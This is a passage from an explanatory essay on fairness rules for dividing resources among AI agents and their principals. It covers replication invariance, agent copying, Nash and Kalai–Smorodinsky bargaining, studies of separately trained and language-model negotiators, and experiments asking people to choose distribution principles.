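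The replication invariance axiom makes scores comparable across groups of different sizes by requiring a group's score to stay the same when every agent is duplicated along with its return. The average, the geometric mean and the minimum satisfy this axiom, but the total doesn't, even though it ranks groups of equal size the same way the average does.

Gini weights satisfy the axiom only if the designer rescales them correctly. Suppose each agent's weight is half that of the next worse-off agent. Two agents then have weights of 2/3 and 1/3, so (1, 4) scores 2 and ranks above (1.8, 1.8). With four agents, the weights are 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. Now (1, 1, 4, 4) scores 1.6 and ranks below (1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8), so duplicating every agent has reversed the ranking.

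The weights that Araar and Duclos use avoid this, because when every agent is duplicated, an agent and its copy together have the weight that the agent had alone. With ρ = 2, the weights are 3/4 and 1/4 for two agents, and 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16 for four, so (1, 4) and (1, 1, 4, 4) both score 1.75. But this replication invariance only applies to duplicating everyone, so it doesn't stop one owner from copying one agent. Three copies facing a single rival still get three quarters of the compute under these weights.

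A single agent with a high enough return can also outrank any group, however large and well off, under the total, the average, the geometric mean and the minimum. A prioritarian sum avoids this if g has a ceiling. With g(U) = U/(1 + U), one agent always contributes less than 1, while two agents with returns of 1.5 together contribute 1.2. The drawback is that any gain to an agent with a return of 9, however large, counts for less than raising another agent's return from 1 to 1.5. A ceiling also doesn't stop copies from dominating, because each copy adds its own contribution.

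### Combining each principal's agents first

Ranking outcomes by the principals' benefits, as in the previous section, also defends against copying, because Ann's share no longer depends on how many agents she runs. The designer has to add up each principal's benefits rather than average them across agents, since applying maximin to average hours per agent would bring back the 90–10 split.

Group prioritarianism, a recent proposal in population ethics, has a similar structure. It applies a concave function g to each group's total well-being and adds the results. For humans and digital minds, the score is g(humans' total) + g(digital minds' total).

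The proposal aims to explain, in terms of well-being alone, why replacing humanity with super-beneficiaries would be wrong. Ordinary prioritarianism doesn't explain this, because its score rises whenever ten much happier digital minds replace one happy human. Under the group version, additional digital minds matter less as their group's total grows, so at some point losing a human matters more than gaining ten of them. If digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, humans get 0.1% of all resources when g is the square root and half when g is the logarithm. Agent 1 gets the same shares in the compute example with k = 1,000, because the calculation is the same.

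It is hard to decide who belongs to which group. If the rule adds up the square roots of the groups' totals, one group with a total of 1,000 scores 31.6, but splitting it into two groups of 500 raises the score to 44.7. This rule would give owners a reason to register their agents as many separate groups. One version of the proposal avoids rewarding splits by treating populations with different groups as incomparable. But then it doesn't imply that dividing a society by oppressing some of its members makes things worse.

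The rule can also favor a small, well-off group. Suppose ten agents have returns of 10 each and 10,000 others have returns of 1 each. The group totals are 100 and 10,000. Under the square root, an extra unit therefore counts ten times as much when it goes to the smaller group, whose members already have ten times the return.

Counting by principal can also be manipulated, because an owner can set up several companies and present each as a separate principal. It doesn't correct inflated returns either, so Ann's total is still too high if she exaggerates what each of her agents gets.

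### Proof of personhood, and copies that matter

Tomašev and colleagues suggest an identity check that allows one account per human. This limits false principals but needs a trusted authority. John Douceur argued in 2002 that a participant in a computer network can almost always pose as many if there is no such authority. Even a perfect identity check doesn't stop people from renting out their accounts. If an account comes with compute worth $10 and its holder would rather have $5, Ann can buy control of as many shares as she can afford. Both sides may be happy with the deal, but it defeats the purpose of giving each person an equal say over how to use the compute.

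Neither defense is adequate if the copies have interests of their own. Splitting 100 hours equally between Ann and Bob leaves each of Ann's nine agents with a ninth of what Bob's agent gets, and a test that admits only humans excludes all the agents. But giving every copy a full claim would let Ann create new claims whenever she liked by making more copies.

Shulman and Bostrom describe this dilemma for a universal basic income. Suppose a budget of 100 units supports 50 humans, who each need at least 1 unit to survive. If 950 digital minds join and everyone gets an equal payment, each receives 0.1 units and the humans can't live on it. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that fairness doesn't require equal payments, since many countries give disabled people extra support to meet their greater needs. If each digital mind needs only 0.05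 units, the budget can meet everyone's needs. But it can support at most 1,000 digital minds alongside the humans, and fast copying could soon produce more.

Shulman and Bostrom therefore also consider rules about creating copies. The creator might have to post a bond that covers a new mind's needs, obtain a permit, or share a single vote with all the copies. They argue that we would accept such rules for humans if humans could duplicate themselves at will. A bond suits shared compute best. Ann could make as many copies as she liked, but she would have to set aside enough of her own 50 hours to support them, so her decision would not reduce Bob's share or leave the copies without enough compute.

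The bond has to last as long as the copies do. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favor deleting old digital minds and replacing them with more productive ones. If Ann could recover her bond by deleting a copy, the rule would reward deletion, which would most harm copies with an interest in continuing to exist.

A designer would also have to decide how many individuals a set of copies contains. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. Two copies that run the same computation on the same inputs may not have twice the interests of one, but after a month of different work they may want different things. Counting copies separately only once they have diverged seems reasonable, though Ann could then get more claims by giving each copy slightly different work.

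## When designers choose different welfare functions

A bond for copied agents works only if someone can impose it on everybody. Ann and Bob may get their agents from different companies, each of which trained its agents to aim for what it considers a fair joint outcome. Even if both companies choose reasonable welfare functions, the agents can still end up with nothing.

Julian Stastny and colleagues studied this problem in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). In their setting, principals train agents separately and deploy them without first agreeing on a rule. They call a game a bargaining problem if it has several Pareto-optimal equilibria and the principals disagree about which is best.

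### Two agreements and a deadlock

Their smallest example is a lopsided version of the meeting game, in which two agents each choose B or S.

| | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays S |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays B | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Agent 1 plays S | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |

Both agents prefer either agreement to a mismatch. The sum rule favors B, which has a total payoff of 5 against 4 for S. Maximin favors S, which gives the worse-off agent 2 rather than 1. If agent 1 follows the sum and agent 2 follows maximin, they play B and S and get nothing. Greed isn't the cause, because they also get nothing if the designers swap rules and each agent plays the agreement the other prefers.

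Purely selfish agents have the same trouble. Each does better by holding out for its preferred agreement if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to yield. In the equilibrium where each yields a third of the time, they fail to agree in five rounds out of nine. Their average returns are 1.33 and 0.67, so each gets less than it would from the agreement it likes least.

The Nash product is 4 for both agreements. If the agents can use a shared coin toss to choose between them, their expected returns are (3, 1.5) and the product rises to 4.5, the highest possible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also selects the coin toss, because it gives each agent three quarters of its maximum return, which is 4 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2.

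The two rules can affect agents differently when the options improve. Suppose the agents discover a third agreement worth (3.6, 1.4). The Nash rule selects it, so agent 2's return falls from 1.5 to 1.4. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule mixes the new agreement with S, which gives returns of about (3.14, 1.57), so both agents gain. Stastny and colleagues say that higher payoffs never leave an agent worse off under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, but this holds only while each agent's maximum stays the same. If B were worth (8, 1) in the original game, the rule would choose (5.6, 1.4), leaving agent 2 worse off. Garrido-Merchán calls the choice between the two rules one "of axiom rather than of optimiser", so better training can't settle it.

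Impartial rules agree on some cases. If the agents' returns are comparable, every rule that satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto ranks (15, 10) above (1, 11).

### Trained agents that failed to agree

Stastny and colleagues tested two learning methods, amTFT and LOLA. An amTFT agent learns one policy that maximizes a given welfare function and another that punishes its partner, and it switches to the punishing policy when the partner seems to defect. A LOLA agent has no explicit welfare function but accounts for how its own behavior changes what its partner learns.

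They then paired agents from separate training runs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome, these agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they shared a welfare function and much worse if they didn't. LOLA agents failed in the lopsided meeting game because agents from different runs had settled on different agreements.

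The most detailed results come from a game in which two agents collect coins on a grid. Some coins require both agents to collect them and reward one agent more, while others can be collected by a particular agent alone. The sum of the agents' rewards is highest if they always collect the joint coins, but an inequality-averse welfare function allows the agent that gains less to take a coin for itself occasionally. A score of 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of these two welfare functions, and 0 means cooperation broke down.

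| Agent 1's rule | Agent 2: sum | Agent 2: inequality-averse | Agent 2: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The scores of 0.12 and 0.92 come from the same two rules, swapped between the agents. In the first case, the agent that gained less from the joint coins probably took compensation that its partner treated as defection. Stastny and colleagues confirm that amTFT agents in this game punished actions that served an impartial welfare function. In the second case, neither agent would have claimed more than its partner would allow.

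The experiments show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is. The agents knew each other's rewards. The amTFT agents trained only on the sum and an inequality-averse variant of it, so nobody tested Nash against Kalai–Smorodinsky. In the meeting game, Stastny and colleagues also discarded runs in which training on the sum produced the egalitarian agreement.

### The price of flexibility

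Stastny and colleagues call agents that accept either rule "norm-adaptive". Such an agent has a set of acceptable welfare functions. If its partner seems to follow a different one, it picks again at random from its set, and it punishes only behavior it classifies as real defection. In the meeting game, pairs failed to coordinate only when their sets had no rule in common.

Flexible agents are easy to exploit. Ignoring the rounds lost while the agents adjust, the designers of the two agents in the meeting game face these average returns:

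| | Agent 2 is flexible | Agent 2 insists on maximin |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 is flexible | (3, 1.5) | (2, 2) |
| Agent 1 insists on the sum | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |

Each designer wants a stubborn agent if the other's is flexible, and a flexible one if the other's is stubborn, so the designers also have a bargaining problem. Stastny and colleagues claim that neither side is worse off when an agent that follows only one rule is replaced by an agent that also accepts others. This is true if the other agent is stubborn, but if agent 2 is already flexible, agent 1 loses a unit of payoff by becoming flexible too.

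They also prove that when two agents follow equilibria chosen by different rules, neither can get more than it would under the equilibrium it likes less. Here, agent 1 can get at most 2 and agent 2 at most 1. A policy that does better against many kinds of partner is not part of an equilibrium, so a partner can exploit it.

### What language models have changed

The agents in those experiments were small networks that couldn't talk. Designers now build negotiators from much more capable models, and they still choose different rules. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) describes a system that aims for the Nash solution, while *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) describes one whose constraints include equitable outcomes. If a buyer used one system and a seller used the other, the systems could treat different prices as fair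 before either made an offer.

Language models usually reach an agreement, but *From Chats to Markets* (2026), which tested them on 160 trading tasks, found that they struggled to reach a good one. Claude's deals came close to the highest possible total gain in 21.2% of tasks, and GPT-5.4's did in 14.5%. Only about 8% of each model's deals were also fairly even, as measured by the Nash product.

In the meeting game, using the same model on both sides doesn't guarantee success. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that copies of some models did badly because they reasoned alike and had no way to decide which should give in. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), agents that could exchange messages coordinated less often than agents that couldn't, although the number of runs was small. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes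 a prompt that makes a model predict its partner's move before choosing its own. This helps if only one agent yields, but the two still fail to meet if each expects the other to be stubborn and yields.

A designer also can't assume that future partners will behave like current ones. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Every model's coordination score was between 0.62 and 0.85, but cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, and developer explained more of the variation than model size did. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive generations.

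In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two language-model agents negotiate for three rounds over how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators and other resources among eight patients. One agent could consult texts on an ethical framework such as utilitarianism or Rawlsian justice. The other had no framework, or had instructions to favor certain demographic groups. Their joint allocation sometimes met fairness criteria that neither agent's own proposal met. But neither version of the second agent defended a reasonable rival rule, so the experiment is better evidence about correcting bias than about settling a disagreement over fairness.

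### Asking people to choose

If designers can't agree on a rule, they could adopt the one that most people would choose. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analyzed the answers of 2,101. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, where some fields were richer than others, and chose a principle for an AI assistant. The assistant could either maximize the group's total harvest by helping in the rich fields or help whoever was worst off. Some participants chose before they knew which field they would get, as in Rawls's thought experiment, and the rest chose afterward.

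Participants who didn't know their field were more likely to favor the worst off in four of the five studies, with odds ratios from 2.2 to 9.3. In the second study the ratio was 2.6, which would raise a share of 40% to about 63%. In the fifth study, which labeled the principles only "Principle A" and "Principle B", the effect was not statistically significant. Participants who chose without knowing their field were also more likely to keep their choice. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst off kept that choice when a new position meant it worked against them, compared with 30% of those who had known their field from the start.

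The fourth study is the most relevant to artificial agents, because participants knew that the other three harvesters were bots. Those who didn't know their own field still favored the worst off more often than those who did, though they almost certainly didn't think the bots needed trees. Some may have been protecting themselves. But mentions of fairness predicted their choices better than attitudes to risk did, so they may have been applying a habit formed among people. Neither explanation would show that bots are owed fairness.

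Support for helping the worst off also depends on which options people are given. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had earlier asked 34 groups of five students to agree on one of four rules for distributing income. Only one group chose to maximize the lowest income, while 23 chose to maximize the average subject to a guaranteed minimum. Weidinger and colleagues didn't offer a rule with a guaranteed minimum, though they suggest testing one.

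Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated the student experiment with language models, and 29 of 33 groups chose to maximize average income with a floor. Results varied with the models used and the language of the agents' personas. Fourteen of 33 groups built from Chinese models chose to maximize the lowest income, compared with four of 33 built from American ones. Fifteen of 34 groups with Spanish-language personas failed to agree, compared with four of 34 with English-language personas.

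Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect in older models. When asked to divide goods fairly, the models rarely minimized inequality, though people often do. But when shown a list of divisions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose the most equal one. Newer results also count against using models as substitutes for human voters. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), only one of twelve models matched the average human offer in a game where the other player could refuse, and none matched what people give when the other player can't refuse.

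### A rule learned from votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, let people vote on rules they had experienced. In each round, four players decided how many of their coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%. One player always had 10 coins, and the other three had equal amounts, between 2 and 10. A mechanism then divided the fund. Koster and colleagues trained networks to imitate human players, then used those networks to train a mechanism to win votes.

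In the main experiment, 2,508 new participants played under the learned mechanism and one of three rivals, then voted.

| Rival mechanism | How it divides the fund | Vote for the learned mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | In proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the share of their own coins that players contributed | 54.5% |

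The learned mechanism also won 62.4% of the vote against trained human referees. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, however, it won 47.4% when starting wealth was most unequal, which isn't reliably different from an even split. *Deep mechanism design* explains why the other two rules do badly when players start with unequal amounts. The libertarian rule widens the gap, which loses the votes of the poorer majority, and equal shares discourage the richest player from contributing.

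The winning mechanism rewarded players for contributing a large share of what they had and paid almost nothing to those who gave less than about half. None of the six rules in the first section can reproduce this, because none of them depends on contributions. If people care this much about free riding, asking them to choose between the sum and maximin leaves out something important to them.

### From a popular rule to a justified one

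A majority can be wrong about fairness. Deck and colleagues warn against inferring what should be done from what people agree on, and Weidinger and colleagues accept that their evidence can inform that question but can't settle it. Koster and colleagues note that training on votes can favor a majority to a minority's disadvantage.

A rule's popularity is better evidence that designers have reason to adopt it than that it is the fairest. In the meeting game, for example, both agents do better with either agreement than with a mismatch. The experiments support using a popular rule to divide benefits among principals, because participants were choosing how to divide rewards among people or supposed people. They give little support for applying it to robots' raw returns.

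Koster and colleagues' method maximizes votes, which is itself an objective, though they say the method relieves researchers of the burden of choosing one. In their model of voters, support depended on payouts relative to starting wealth, so a coin paid to someone who started with 2 counted five times as much as one paid to someone who started with 10.

Any method of combining designers' views about fairness needs a rule for weighing those views, and designers can disagree about that rule too. Suppose that two designers favor the sum and one favors maximin, and that the joint policies are A = (12, 9, 1), B = (7, 7, 4) and C = (5, 5, 5). A majority vote selects A. If each designer's scores are scaled from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best, maximin among the designers selects B, because its lowest score is 0.43, while A and C each score 0 with at least one designer. The designers would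 then have to choose between majority vote and maximin, and voting on that choice could raise the same dispute again.

The regress does not always prevent a decision. If one designer favors the sum, one maximin and one the Nash product, B beats both A and C in a majority vote. B also has the highest total of rescaled scores, and its lowest score is higher than the lowest score of A or C. These designers can therefore choose B without deciding which method of combining their views is right.

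Chaki and colleagues use Arrow's theorem to argue that no debate protocol can guarantee a fair result. Designers can avoid the theorem's conclusion if they can compare strengths of preference on a common scale, as with the agents' returns.

Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to deliberate about the axioms themselves. Designers could also drop the axioms and let the agents bargain. Garrido-Merchán describes the standard model, in which two agents take turns proposing how to split a pie and discount their shares by a factor of δ for each round of delay. The first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ), or 53% if δ is 0.9, and the split approaches the Nash solution as the agents become more patient. But if the proposer's discount factor is 0.99 and the other agent's is 0.9, the proposer gets about 92%. The split would then depend on a setting that an engineer chose to keep training stable.

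*Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) has the agents agree on a shared lottery over joint plans, and compares the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky, egalitarian and utilitarian rules for choosing it. Designers might find it easier to agree on such a lottery before they know which role their agents will have. In the meeting game, a designer with an equal chance of either role expects 2.5 from B and 2 from S, so two designers who care only about expected returns would both choose B. Two very cautious designers would both choose S, but a cautious designer might still disagree with a bold one. A company that knows its agents will usually be sellers also has no reason to ignore that when it bargains.
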